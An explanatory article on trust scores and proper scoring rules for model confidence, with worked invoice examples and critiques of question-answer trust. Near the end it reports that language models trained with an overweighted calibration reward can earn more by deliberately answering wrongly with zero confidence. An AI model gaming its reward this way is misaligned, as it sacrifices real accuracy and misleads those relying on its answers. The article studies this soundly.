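# Trust scores for individual model outputs: how they are built from predictions and correct answers, and how reviewers use them

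## What is a trust score, and what is it compared with?

A trust score is a number that expresses how far someone should rely on one particular output of a machine-learning model, such as an image label, a forecast, a written answer, or a field copied from a document. Accuracy is the share of a model's outputs that are correct, so it doesn't identify which outputs are wrong. A clerk who knows that a model gets nine invoices in ten right still doesn't know which of today's invoices to check. Organisations use trust scores to decide which outputs to accept automatically and which to escalate (send to a person).

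Researchers and software companies have built trust scores from different kinds of information, including the model's stated confidence, the distance between a new input and past ones, agreement between two models, and checks on an invoice's arithmetic. The way to test any of these scores is to compare it with a record of which outputs were correct.

### One invoice and one clerk

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) includes a made-up invoice as an example for evaluators, with a taxable subtotal of 60,750.00 rupees, tax of 10,772.50 and a total due of 71,522.50. Suppose an accounts department gives a model a scan of this invoice and asks for the total. The model returns 71,522.50, with a confidence of .95. Later, a clerk opens the scan and types in the total printed there.

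The value that the model returned is its prediction, or output. The clerk's entry is the ground truth, or reference answer, which everyone treats as correct. Confidence is a number between 0 and 1 that the model generates for this one output or that software reads from the model's internal probabilities. Correctness is the result of comparing the prediction with the ground truth, and evaluators usually record it as 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. If the model had returned the subtotal, 60,750.00, correctness would be 0 regardless of confidence.

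The comparison needs a rule for what counts as a match. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Singaporean bank OCBC, treats two amounts as equal if they differ by no more than half a cent once the software has removed currency signs and thousands separators. Its looser rule for dates compares the numbers in any order. This handles the many formats that companies print, but it would also accept 3 April in place of 4 March. A rule this lenient can hide real errors before anyone computes a score.

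The clerk can be wrong too. If the clerk approves a wrong total, the record will list that output as correct, and any score later checked against that record will look better or worse than it should. Lonkar asks evaluators to count separately the machine errors that reviewers correct, the machine errors they accept, and the correct values they needlessly change.

### Before the check and after it

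A retrospective score is a trust score computed after the ground truth for an output is available. An evaluator who has the clerk's entry can reward confidence in a right answer and penalize confidence in a wrong one. Question-answer trust, which *Towards Trustworthy Healthcare AI* (2022) applied to chest X-ray screening, is a retrospective score. Such a score comes too late to help the clerk decide whether to open the invoice, but it is useful for assessing the model over many past outputs.

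A predictive score is available before the correct answer is known. The simplest example is the model's own confidence. Engineers can also build a predictive score from past errors. *Trust-Aware Predictive Emissions Monitoring for Gas Turbine Fleets with Limited Labelled Data* (2026) does this for a model that estimates a turbine's emissions. Each estimate comes with four signals: how far the input lies from the bulk of the training data, two measures of the model's uncertainty, and a confidence figure for the emissions value. A second model, trained on a validation set with known emissions, uses these signals to predict the size of the error in a new estimate. The software converts this expected error to a trust score from 0 to 100.

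Computing that score doesn't require measuring the new emissions, but the conversion from signals to expected error came entirely from cases where the answer was available. Jin and colleagues' system for scoring invoice fields also learns from known answers, using roughly 800 to 2,600 past fields at a time, each labeled by whether the extracted value was right. They list this need for labels as a limitation, but argue that financial institutions hold large archives of approved documents and have to sample-check processed items anyway. That seems a fair answer for a bank with recurring paperwork, but a firm starting on a new kind of document would have to pay for the first labels.

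A model produces raw confidence without any labels, but checking what that confidence means requires correct answers. For Microsoft's document-reading service, *Interpret and improve accuracy and confidence scores* explains a confidence of .95 as a prediction that is likely correct 19 times out of 20. A company can test whether this holds for its own invoices by checking them and counting how many predictions at that confidence are correct. In *Automated Population-Level Audit Assurance via AI-Based Document Intelligence* (2026), the average confidence over the extracted fields was .781, while the audit review put extraction accuracy at 1.00. Reviewers could not have seen from the confidences alone that they were too low.

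Past ground truth is therefore used either to build the predictive score or to test it. *To Trust or Not to Trust a Regressor* (2021) distinguishes "trustworthy" predictions from "correct" ones. A prediction is trustworthy if it is in line with the training data, which a computer can judge without the answer, and correct only if it agrees with the answer. The paper's experiments test the expectation that trustworthy predictions are more often accurate.

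### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

In ordinary speech, trust is an attitude that people hold. The clerk trusts the model if she believes it reads totals well, and the model is trustworthy if it does read them well. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) make this distinction in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, treating trust as an attitude of the person and trustworthiness as a property of the system. According to *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), philosophers and psychologists agree on this distinction, and also that both trust and trustworthiness depend on context. For example, the clerk may trust the model with printed totals but not with handwritten ones.

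Trust and trustworthiness can exist without each other. Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. A clerk who trusts the model because the screen looks professional has unwarranted trust, even if the model is good. They propose testing this by measuring people's trust, making the model better or worse, and measuring again. If people's trust doesn't change, it wasn't based on the model's quality.

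Reliance is what the clerk does, such as approving a total without opening the scan. A clerk with a long queue may rely on a model she does not much trust. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. They argue for measuring reliance directly, because trust questionnaires do not show whether people accept correct advice and reject wrong advice.

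A trust score is a number calculated for one output, and the clerk may or may not look at the score. It is not an attitude or a behaviour, and it does not establish that a system is trustworthy. Ghobrial, Hond and colleagues (2023), in *A Trustworthiness Score to Evaluate DNN Predictions*, point out that checking whether an output is correct takes some reference, which a system in operation usually lacks. A predictive score has to use something else in place of the reference, and designers have chosen such different substitutes that it is hard to tell from the name what a score is based on.

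Ghobrial and colleagues score software's detections of people in images by looking for a face, a palm or legs where the software has marked a person, then adding up the weighted areas of overlap. The result is a kind of area, so it need not lie between 0 and 1. *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (2018) scores a new input by comparing it with its nearest labelled neighbours. Fiddler, a company that sells monitoring software, uses "Trust Scores" to mean ratings of generated text for safety, toxicity, faithfulness, relevance and coherence. A polite and harmless answer can do well on toxicity and still be false. Readers who meet a "trust score" in a product or a paper need the formula first, because an 80 on the turbine scale, a confidence of .80 and a toxicity rating of .8 have no common meaning.

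### Calibration and discrimination

Evaluators use outputs with known correctness to check a score's calibration and discrimination. A score is well calibrated if its values match the observed accuracy, so that about 70% of outputs with a confidence of .70 are correct. It discriminates well if correct outputs tend to score higher than incorrect ones, which depends only on the order of the scores.

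Calibration is a property of a group of outputs. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) illustrates this with ten outputs that all have a confidence of .70. If seven are correct, the model is perfectly calibrated on them. A single output is either right or wrong, so a confidence of .70 is off by .30 if the output is right and by .70 if it is wrong, and neither gap is evidence of bad calibration. If the invoice total is wrong at a confidence of .95, that alone does not show that .95 was the wrong confidence to give.

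A score can rank cases well but give inaccurate probabilities, or the reverse. *A clinician's guide for developing a prediction model* gives the example of a medical model that puts one patient's risk at 7% and another's at 1%, when the observed risks are 70% and 10%. The model ranks the two patients correctly but underestimates both risks tenfold. Ranking is enough for a department that can check fifty invoices a day and wants to pick the fifty most doubtful. But a department that wants to know how many errors remain among the unchecked invoices needs accurate probabilities.

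### Three measures on ten outputs

Suppose the clerk has now checked ten invoice totals. Here $p_i$ is the model's confidence in output $i$, $y_i$ is 1 if that output is correct and 0 if not, and $n$ is the number of outputs.

| Confidence | Correct? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| .95 | yes | .0025 |
| .95 | yes | .0025 |
| .90 | yes | .0100 |
| .90 | no | .8100 |
| .80 | yes | .0400 |
| .80 | yes | .0400 |
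| .70 | no | .4900 |
| .60 | yes | .1600 |
| .60 | no | .3600 |
| .40 | no | .1600 |

Six of the ten are correct, so accuracy is .60. The mean confidence is .76. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls mean confidence minus accuracy, here .16, the calibration gap. It is positive when a model is overconfident overall and negative when it is underconfident.

**The Brier score** is the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness, and lower is better:

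$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

The squared errors in the table add up to 2.075, which gives a Brier score of .2075. The four wrong outputs account for 1.82 of that sum, including .81 from the one at .90.

The reason for squaring is that it makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule, one under which a forecaster does best on average by reporting the probability it believes. Suppose the believed probability is $q$ and the reported one is $p$. The expected penalty is

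$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The last term does not depend on the report, so the penalty is smallest at $p = q$. If the penalty were the absolute difference between $p$ and $y$, a forecaster who believed .70 would do best by exaggerating and reporting 1.

**Expected calibration error (ECE)** sorts outputs into bins of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. With $B_m$ for the outputs in bin $m$ and $|B_m|$ for their number,

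$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{mean confidence}(B_m)\bigr|$$

With bins of width .2, each including its lower edge, the ten outputs fall into three bins. The bin from .4 to .6 holds one wrong output at .40, a gap of .40. The bin from .6 to .8 holds three outputs with a mean confidence of .633 and an accuracy of .333, a gap of .30. The top bin holds six outputs with a mean confidence of .883 and an accuracy of .833, a gap of .05. Weighting the gaps by the number of outputs gives

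$$.1 \times .40 + .3 \times .30 + .6 \times .05 = .16$$

The choice of bins affects the result. With bins of width .1, the same ten outputs have an ECE of .24. The two correct outputs at .80, where the model was underconfident, now have their own bin and no longer offset overconfident outputs nearby. Small samples also add noise, and ten outputs are far too few to judge a model. The single output at .40 could only have produced a gap of .40 or .60, however good the model. Lane notes that even a perfectly calibrated model will usually show some measured error on finite data.

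**AUROC** (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct output scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. A value of .5 is what random ranking would give, and 1 is perfect separation. Following the pairwise form in *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026), with $P$ for the correct outputs and $N$ for the incorrect ones,

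$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{|P||N|}\sum_{i \in P}\sum_{j \in N}\Bigl[\mathbf{1}\{p_i > p_j\} + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{1}\{p_i = p_j\}\Bigr]$$

The bracket is 1 if the correct output scores higher, one half if the two tie, and 0 otherwise. Six correct and four incorrect outputs make 24 pairs. Two correct outputs score higher than the incorrect output at .90 and one ties with it, adding 2.5. The incorrect output at .70 adds 5, the one at .60 adds 5.5, and the one at .40 adds 6. The total is 19 out of 24, or .79. For comparison, the confidence signals that Jin and colleagues took directly from two commercial and open models reached between .54 and .74 on document fields.

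### Changing the numbers without changing the order

Halving every confidence changes .95 to .475 and .40 to .20. The scores stay in the same order and ties remain ties, so the 24 comparisons come out as before. The other two measures change, as the table shows. Its last column is for a model that gives every output the same confidence, .60.

| | Original scores | Halved scores | .60 for every output |
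|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | .76 | .38 | .60 |
| Calibration gap | +.16 | −.22 | 0 |
| ECE (bins of width .2) | .16 | .25 | 0 |
| Brier score | .2075 | .2519 | .2400 |
| AUROC | .79 | .79 | .50 |

Halving the scores has made the overconfident model underconfident. A department that reviews the four lowest-scoring totals would still review the same four and catch three of the four errors. A department that accepts every total scoring .80 or above used to accept six, one of them wrong. It would now accept none, and would have to lower its threshold to .40 to accept the same six.

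The constant score of .60 has no calibration error but is useless for choosing which invoices to check. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) criticise ECE because a model can push it toward zero by always reporting its overall accuracy. The Brier score is worse for the constant (.24) than for the original ten scores (.2075) because it depends on discrimination as well as calibration. The original scores are less well calibrated than the constant despite their lower Brier score, so a lower Brier score does not always mean better calibration, although ffrench-Constant and colleagues read it that way.

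Brier scores also depend on how hard the task is. If accuracy is $a$, a constant confidence of $a$ gives a Brier score of $a(1-a)$, which is .24 for the invoices. Random guessing on four-option questions with a confidence of .25 gives .1875. This is the baseline in *Confidence Bench*, and five of the fifteen language models in that test did worse. A Brier score of .20 would therefore be better than the constant-confidence score on the invoices but worse than random guessing on the four-option questions.

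Any strictly increasing change of scale, such as halving, does not change AUROC. An engineer with enough checked outputs can therefore fit such a change to correct badly scaled confidences, but this will not help a model that ranks its errors above its correct answers. A change that creates ties can change AUROC. Suppose the software shows the clerk only "high" for confidences of .90 and above, "medium" for .70 to .80 and "low" for the rest. Some correct and incorrect outputs that had different confidences now share a label, and AUROC on the ten invoices falls from .79 to .69.

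## How is an output scored once the correct answer is known?

The simplest retrospective score is correctness. A wrong invoice total gets 0 whether the model's confidence was .95 or .40, although a clerk who reads the confidences is much more likely to approve a total marked .95. *How Much Can We Really Trust You?* (Wong, Wang and Hryniowski, 2020) proposed a score called question-answer trust, which combines correctness with confidence. Researchers have since applied it to financial models, chest X-rays and videos of medical training. The score is easy to compute and read, but its formula often lets a model score higher by overstating its confidence.

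### Question-answer trust

Wong and colleagues begin with two thought experiments about an oracle who knows every correct answer and watches another person answer questions. They ask how much the oracle would trust a person who gives wrong answers with great confidence, and how much the oracle would trust one who gives right answers hesitantly. They assume that trust falls as confidence in wrong answers rises and as confidence in right answers drops.

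In support, they cite a 2019 psychology experiment by Tenney and colleagues, in which participants assessed overconfident and cautious people and then learned how well those people had done. The participants rated the overconfident people less favourably and avoided them as collaborators. They also rated cautious people below more confident ones. This evidence about how people judge one another makes the score intuitive, but it doesn't show that a model with a higher score is more reliable.

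The formula turns the two assumptions into a number. With $C$ for the model's confidence in its answer,

$$Q = \begin{cases} C^{\alpha} & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ (1-C)^{\beta} & \text{if the answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive numbers that adjust the reward for confidence in right answers and the penalty for confidence in wrong ones. Wong and colleagues set both to 1. The score $Q$ is then the confidence for a right answer and one minus the confidence for a wrong answer, so it lies between 0 and 1. The ten invoice totals from the earlier example score as follows.

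| Confidence | Correct? | Question-answer trust |
|---|---|---|
| .95 | yes | .95 |
| .95 | yes | .95 |
| .90 | yes | .90 |
| .90 | no | .10 |
| .80 | yes | .80 |
| .80 | yes | .80 |
| .70 | no | .30 |
| .60 | yes | .60 |
| .60 | no | .40 |
| .40 | no | .60 |

The mean score is .64. The wrong total with a confidence of .90 scores lowest, and it is the error the clerk is most likely to miss. But the wrong total at .40 and the right total at .60 both score .60, and a wrong total with a confidence of 0 would score 1, the maximum. The score measures how well the confidence matched the outcome, so a high score doesn't mean that the output was right or that anyone should have relied on it.

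### From one answer to a whole model

Wong and colleagues build three summaries from the scores of individual answers. They designed the summaries for classification, where a model picks one label from a fixed list.

**The trust density** is the distribution of question-answer trust within one class, such as all pictures of water bottles. It is drawn as a smoothed histogram.

**The trust spectrum** is the set of class averages. For a class $z$ with $N_z$ questions, the average is

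$$T(z) = \frac{1}{N_z}\sum_{i \in z} Q_i$$

**NetTrustScore** reduces the spectrum to one number for the whole model by weighting each class average by $P(z)$, the probability that the class occurs:

$$\text{NetTrustScore} = \sum_{z} P(z)\,T(z)$$

If the weights are the shares of each class in the test data, NetTrustScore is the mean of $Q$ over all the answers. *Human-in-the-loop online multi-agent approach to increase trustworthiness in ML models* (2022) instead defines NetTrustScore as a plain average over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The two versions give the same score only when the classes are equally common or have equal averages.

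Wong and colleagues also leave some doubt about what puts a question into a class. Their notation uses the correct label, but they describe a class as the questions that the model answered with that label. Grouping by correct label shows how the model handles pictures of water bottles, whereas grouping by the model's answer shows how to treat a picture that it has called a water bottle. Invoice totals have no fixed list of answers, so an accounts department would have to group them another way, such as by supplier.

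### Four networks and 2,500 images

Wong and colleagues tested the measures on four image-recognition networks, using 2,500 pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They took a network's confidence to be its softmax output, the probability it assigned to its chosen label. These networks are old, but the published averages are enough to show how the score is built.

| Network | Accuracy | Mean confidence when right | Mean confidence when wrong | NetTrustScore |
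|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V1 | 64.5% | .839 | .515 | .713 |
| ShuffleNet-V2 | 66.1% | .839 | .502 | .723 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 68.7% | .845 | .493 | .739 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.6% | .887 | .565 | .776 |

With both coefficients at 1, anyone can rebuild the last column from the other three. ResNet-50's right answers contribute their mean confidence, and its wrong answers contribute one minus theirs:

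$$.756 \times .887 + .244 \times (1 - .565) = .671 + .106 = .777$$

The difference from the published .776 is within the rounding of the inputs. The same calculation reproduces the scores of the other three networks.

ResNet-50 is 6.9 percentage points more accurate than MobileNet-V2, but its NetTrustScore is only 3.7 points higher. Wong and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to ResNet-50's greater confidence when it is wrong, but this is only part of the reason. Suppose both networks had MobileNet-V2's confidences, .845 when right and .493 when wrong. A right answer would then score .845 and a wrong one .507, so a 6.9-point lead in accuracy would produce only a 2.3-point lead in trust. ResNet-50's higher confidence adds 3.2 points when it is right and subtracts 1.8 when it is wrong.

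A typical wrong answer from these networks still scores about half a point, so the scale compresses differences in accuracy. In the extreme case, a network that reported .50 for every picture would score .50 however often it was right. This also weakens the paper's conclusion that the three small networks are "quite comparable" to ResNet-50 in trustworthiness. MobileNet-V1 trails ResNet-50 by 11 points in accuracy but by about 6 in NetTrustScore, and much of that narrowing would happen with any networks whose wrong answers had middling confidence.

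NetTrustScore ranks the four networks in the same order as accuracy. The two columns of mean confidence are more informative. ResNet-50 has the highest NetTrustScore but the smallest gap between mean confidence on correct and incorrect answers, .322, compared with .352 for MobileNet-V2. Someone who wants to catch errors by checking low-confidence answers might therefore also consider MobileNet-V2, although a difference between two averages isn't enough to determine which network ranks its answers better.

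The method seems most useful at the class level. All four networks had low average scores for "screen" and "monitor". These labels overlap in ordinary English, so the low averages may be partly due to the ground truth, but an engineer would want to know about the problem either way. For "hammer", MobileNet-V2 and ShuffleNet-V2 had almost the same average but very different densities. MobileNet-V2's scores clustered at the two extremes, so its confidence was either well placed or badly misplaced, while more of ShuffleNet-V2's scores lay in the middle.

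### The trust matrix

*Where Does Trust Break Down?* (Hryniowski, Wang and Wong, 2020) introduced the trust matrix to show which wrong answers cause a low class average. It resembles a confusion matrix, which counts how often a model gives each answer for each correct label, but each cell instead holds the mean question-answer trust for one pairing of correct label and model answer. Cells on the diagonal are for right answers, and each of the others is for a particular mistake.

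A low value off the diagonal marks a mistake that the model makes with high confidence, as when ResNet-50 confused street signs and switches. Hryniowski and colleagues recommend collecting more training data for these cases. A high value off the diagonal marks a mistake made with low confidence, as with ResNet-50's confusion of laptops and water bottles. The researchers suggest passing such cases to a second classifier, since the low confidence gives some warning of a doubtful answer. The matrix doesn't show how often each mistake occurs, so an engineer would also need the confusion matrix to decide which cells deserve attention.

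Hryniowski and colleagues also split NetTrustScore into an average for right answers and an average for wrong ones. ResNet-50 scores .887 and .435, and MobileNet-V2 scores .845 and .507. With both coefficients at 1, the first average is the model's mean confidence when it is right, and the second is one minus its mean confidence when it is wrong, so the split repeats information from two columns of the earlier table. They argue that MobileNet-V2's higher score for wrong answers is desirable because a person or another system can detect its errors more easily. That is reasonable, as long as the model does not also have low confidence in its right answers.

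For "monitor", they plotted separate trust densities for right and wrong answers. ResNet-50's right answers mostly had middling scores. Some of its wrong answers scored near 0, where the network was confidently wrong, and the rest overlapped with the right answers. They call the overlap undesirable because it makes right and wrong answers hard to tell apart. That is true in the middle of the scale, where a trust of .50 means a confidence of .50 whether the answer is right or wrong. Near the top, right and wrong answers would be easy to tell apart by confidence, because a trust of .90 comes from a confidence of .90 in a right answer but .10 in a wrong one.

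### Later uses

Later researchers have mostly kept both coefficients at 1 and changed which answers they average. *Insights into Fairness through Trust* (2020), for instance, also divides the answers of financial models by people's demographic group.

In *A Trustworthy Framework for Medical Image Analysis with Deep Learning*, Ma, He and colleagues (2022) trained networks to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Their network produces one number per image. They chose a cut-off on a separate set of images, then rescaled the numbers so that those below the cut-off fell between 0 and .5 and those above it between .5 and 1. They averaged trust over only the 200 infected patients in the test set, and their best model scored .964.

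Ma and colleagues also used the score to compare training methods. A baseline model recognised 87.0% of the infected patients and had a trust score of .918. Adding a stage of training on unlabelled images raised these figures to 93.5% and .952. The baseline's trust score is higher than its detection rate, so the missed patients must have received substantial scores too. Even if every recognised patient had scored the maximum of 1, the missed ones would have to average about .37 to produce .918. False alarms cannot lower the trust score because the average excludes healthy patients.

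*Airway Skill Assessment with Spatiotemporal Attention Mechanisms Using Human Gaze* (Ainam, Rahul and colleagues, 2025) uses the score in medical training. The model watches a video of someone inserting a breathing tube into a manikin and predicts whether the attempt succeeded. The dataset has 454 recordings of 18 people, with 325 successful attempts and 129 unsuccessful ones. When the model also received data on where the person was looking, trust for the successful class rose from .741 to .906, while trust for the unsuccessful class changed little, from .943 to .935.

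Adding gaze data raised the model's accuracy from 89.8% to 93.2%, and its sensitivity (the share of positive cases it recognised) from 73.7% to 95.8%. Ainam and colleagues conclude that gaze data make the model more trustworthy, but the trust score may have risen largely because the model was right more often.

They also say clinicians should accept a model only if its NetTrustScore is above .8. That threshold has no fixed meaning, because a model that is always certain but wrong one time in five scores .80, and so does a model that is never wrong but always reports a confidence of .80. Whether a model passes can also depend on how the class scores are weighted. For the model without gaze data, a plain average of the two class scores is .84, which passes, but weighting them by the number of recordings in each class gives just under .80, which fails.

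### Does the score reward honest confidence?

Under a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score, honest confidence does best on average. To test question-answer trust in the same way, suppose an output has probability $p$ of being correct and the model reports a confidence of $C$. With both coefficients at 1, the expected question-answer trust is

$$pC + (1-p)(1-C) = (1-p) + (2p-1)\,C$$

For a given $p$, the average score is a straight line in $C$. The line slopes upward when $p$ is above one half, so the best report is 1, and downward when $p$ is below one half, so the best report is 0. The report makes no difference only when $p$ is exactly one half. A model that is right 70% of the time averages .58 if it reports .70, and .70 if it reports 1.

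This is the same flaw that the absolute-difference penalty has. With both coefficients at 1, question-answer trust is one minus the absolute difference between confidence and correctness, so maximising trust is the same as minimising that penalty. Statisticians knew about the problem long before 2020. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) and *Evaluating Probability Forecasts* (Lai, Gross and Shen, 2011) both give the absolute difference as an example of a rule that is not proper.

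The ten invoices show the effect on a small scale. Suppose an engineer rounds every confidence to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. This changes the reported confidences but not the answers.

| | Original confidences | Rounded to 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean question-answer trust (higher is better) | .64 | .70 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | .2075 | .30 |
| ECE, bins of width .2 (lower is better) | .16 | .30 |
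| AUROC (higher is better) | .79 | .63 |

Trust improves while the other three measures get worse. The six correct totals gain a combined 1.00 in trust, and the wrong total with a confidence of .40 gains .40 because its confidence drops to 0. The three wrong totals with confidences above one half lose a combined .80. Nine of the ten totals now have a confidence of 1, including three wrong ones, so the clerk can no longer use the confidences to decide which of the nine to check.

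A model can get a higher trust score by reporting 1 only for outputs that are more likely right than wrong, and 0 for the rest, than by reporting 1 for every output. Reporting 1 every time would make its trust score equal to its accuracy, which for ResNet-50 is .756, below the .776 it obtained.

*Properization* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2018) describes a general way to repair such a rule. The evaluator takes the reported probability, finds the report with the best expected score for someone who believes that probability, and scores that report instead. Exaggerating then brings no advantage, because the evaluator already substitutes the best-scoring report. For the absolute difference, the repaired rule rounds each probability to 0 or 1 and counts the mismatches. On the invoices, this gives a trust of .70 from either column of the table. The repaired rule is proper but not strictly proper, meaning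 that an honest report gets the best expected score but other reports can tie with it. Reports of .60 and .95 get the same score, so the repair discards most of the information in the confidences.

*Trust, or Don't Predict* (Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and colleagues, 2025) proposes another linear measure, for models that may decline to answer. A prediction whose confidence is above a chosen threshold earns an amount proportional to its confidence if it is right and loses the same amount if it is wrong. The measure is meant to penalise overconfident errors, and in tests on image data and artificial models it exposed models that made them. But the expected gain from an answer is proportional to $(2p-1)C$, where $p$ is the chance that the answer is right and $C$ is its confidence, so a confidence of 1 still gives the highest expected score whenever $p$ is above one half.

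### Can other coefficients fix it?

Wong and colleagues suggest raising $\beta$ to penalise overconfidence more heavily where wrong answers do serious harm, as in clinical decision support, but the extra penalty falls mostly on wrong answers given with less confidence. A wrong answer with a confidence of 1 scores 0 whatever $\beta$ is. Going from $\beta = 1$ to $\beta = 2$ lowers the score of a wrong answer with a confidence of .95 from .05 to .0025, and that of a wrong answer with a confidence of .50 from .50 to .25.

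Raising $\beta$ therefore increases the gain from overstating confidence. When $\alpha = 1$ and a model is right 70% of the time, raising $\beta$ from 1 to 2 lowers its average score from .58 to .517 if it reports a confidence of .70. If it reports 1, its average stays at .70.

The same happens for any pair of coefficients that are both at least 1. The expected score is

$$pC^{\alpha} + (1-p)(1-C)^{\beta}$$

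Each term is then either a straight line in $C$ or a curve that bends upward. Their sum is too, so it reaches its highest value at one end of the range. It equals $p$ at $C = 1$ and $1-p$ at $C = 0$, so the best report is 1 for every output with a better than even chance of being right. Neither coefficient appears in those two values, so raising $\beta$ doesn't change the probability above which 1 is the best report.

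Coefficients below 1 bend the curves the other way and can put the best report between the ends. With $\alpha = \beta = \tfrac{1}{2}$, setting the derivative of the expected score to zero gives

$$C^{*} = \frac{p^2}{p^2 + (1-p)^2}$$

For $p = .70$, this is $.49/.58$, or about .845. The model's average score is .762 with that report, .750 with an honest report of .70, and .70 with a report of 1. Some exaggeration therefore still raises the average score, but exaggerating all the way to 1 lowers it.

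Smaller coefficients bring the best report closer to $p$. If both are .1, the best report for $p = .70$ is about .72, but nearly all scores are then near the top of the scale, and even a right answer with a confidence of .50 scores .93. No pair of positive coefficients makes honesty best at every $p$, because that would require $\alpha p^{\alpha} = \beta(1-p)^{\beta}$ for every $p$. The left side rises with $p$ and the right side falls, so they are equal at only one point.

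Brehmer and Gneiting's repair works better with the square-root version than it did with coefficients of 1. It replaces each reported $p$ with its best report $C^{*}$, so a right answer scores $p/\sqrt{p^2+(1-p)^2}$ and a wrong answer scores $(1-p)/\sqrt{p^2+(1-p)^2}$. This is the spherical score, a strictly proper rule that Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace to psychology in the 1960s. Like question-answer trust, it gives higher scores to confident right answers and lower scores to confident wrong ones. It also gives no reason to exaggerate confidence, although the formula is harder to explain to a clerk.

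### The Brier and logarithmic rules

According to Waghmare and Ziegel, the meteorologist Glenn Brier in 1950 was the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. The main alternative to Brier's squared difference is the logarithmic rule, which I. J. Good published in 1952. Its penalty is $-\ln C$ for a right answer and $-\ln(1-C)$ for a wrong one.

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, give a short proof that the logarithmic rule is proper. They treat the negative of the penalty as a reward, so that the expected reward is $p\ln C + (1-p)\ln(1-C)$. Its slope is

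$$\frac{p}{C} - \frac{1-p}{1-C}$$

This is zero only when $C = p$. The curve bends downward everywhere, so that point is its maximum.

The same method can test any rule that gives a reward of $f(C)$ for a right answer and $g(C)$ for a wrong one. For an honest report to maximize the expected reward, the slope of that reward must be zero at $C = p$, so $p f'(p) + (1-p) g'(p) = 0$ for every $p$. The main theorem in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes a condition of this kind. For question-answer trust with coefficients of 1, the slopes of $f$ and $g$ are 1 and −1, so the left side of the equation is $2p - 1$, which is zero only at $p = 1/2$.

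The table shows the expected result under each rule for an output with a 70% chance of being right. Higher is better in the three trust columns, and lower is better in the last two.

| Reported confidence | Trust, α = β = 1 | Trust, α = 1, β = 2 | Trust, α = β = ½ | Brier | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| .50 | .50 | .43 | .71 | .25 | .69 |
| .70 | .58 | .52 | .75 | .21 | .61 |
| .90 | .66 | .63 | .76 | .25 | .76 |
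| 1 | .70 | .70 | .70 | .30 | infinite |

Question-answer trust with both coefficients set to 2 still differs from the Brier score, because the two rules square different quantities. For a right answer at .70 confidence, question-answer trust squares the confidence and gives a score of .49, while the Brier score squares the shortfall from certainty, .30, and gives a penalty of .09. A power of 2 also makes a forecaster's best report match their actual belief. According to Brehmer and Gneiting's formula for penalties that raise the shortfall to some power, a forecaster who believes .70 should report about .845 if the power is 1.5 and about .60 if it is 3.

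Brier and logarithmic scores differ in how they penalize a confident error. The Brier penalty for a single answer is at most 1, but the logarithmic penalty for a wrong answer with a confidence of 1 is infinite. The mean logarithmic penalty for the ten invoices is .61 with their original confidences and infinite after rounding. Bani-Harouni and colleagues avoid infinite values in training by treating all confidences within a small distance of 0 as equal, and likewise those near 1, so the model can't learn to distinguish between confidences within either range.

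Proper rules can rank two imperfect models differently, and Waghmare and Ziegel note that this can happen even with unlimited data. Suppose two models give the same answers and are right 97% of the time, but one always reports .999 and the other always reports .90. Lower scores are better under both rules used here. The model that reports .999 has the better Brier score, .030 against .034. The model that reports .90 has the better logarithmic score, .171 against .208, because the logarithmic rule heavily penalises the 3% of answers that are wrong at .999. Choosing between proper rules therefore requires a judgement about which mistakes matter, and a hospital that fears rare, confident errors might prefer the logarithmic ranking.

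A proper rule also does not by itself reward correct answers. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0 gets a perfect Brier score and a perfect question-answer trust. This hardly matters when evaluating a finished model, but it matters a great deal in training. Tan and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, to answer questions and state its confidence. When they used only the Brier or the logarithmic rule as the reward, accuracy fell almost to zero on all four question sets.

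Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, avoid this by combining the Brier rule with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. They prove that the combination favours both accuracy and calibration, and they report better calibration with accuracy largely preserved. With the Brier penalty at its normal weight, an answer that has probability $p$ of being right and is given with confidence $p$ earns $p^2$ on average, so answers more likely to be right always earn more. If the Brier penalty counts double, the average becomes $p(2p-1)$, which is negative when $p$ is below one half. The model then earns more by deliberately giving a wrong answer with a confidence of 0, which earns 0. Tan and colleagues found signs of this on hard questions from which they had removed some of the source texts. Accuracy was 21% when the reward was for correctness alone, 20% with the normal weight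 and 10% with the double weight.

### The score as a diagnostic

Defenders of question-answer trust can reply that it was never meant to be a training target. Wong and colleagues wanted measures that were simple to compute and easy to interpret, and they called their proposals "by no means perfect". The four image classifiers they tested were trained without trust scores, so training could not have adjusted the networks' confidences to raise those scores. For a fixed model, a low class average or a dark cell in the trust matrix can still help reviewers find a group of confident errors, even though the scoring rule is improper.

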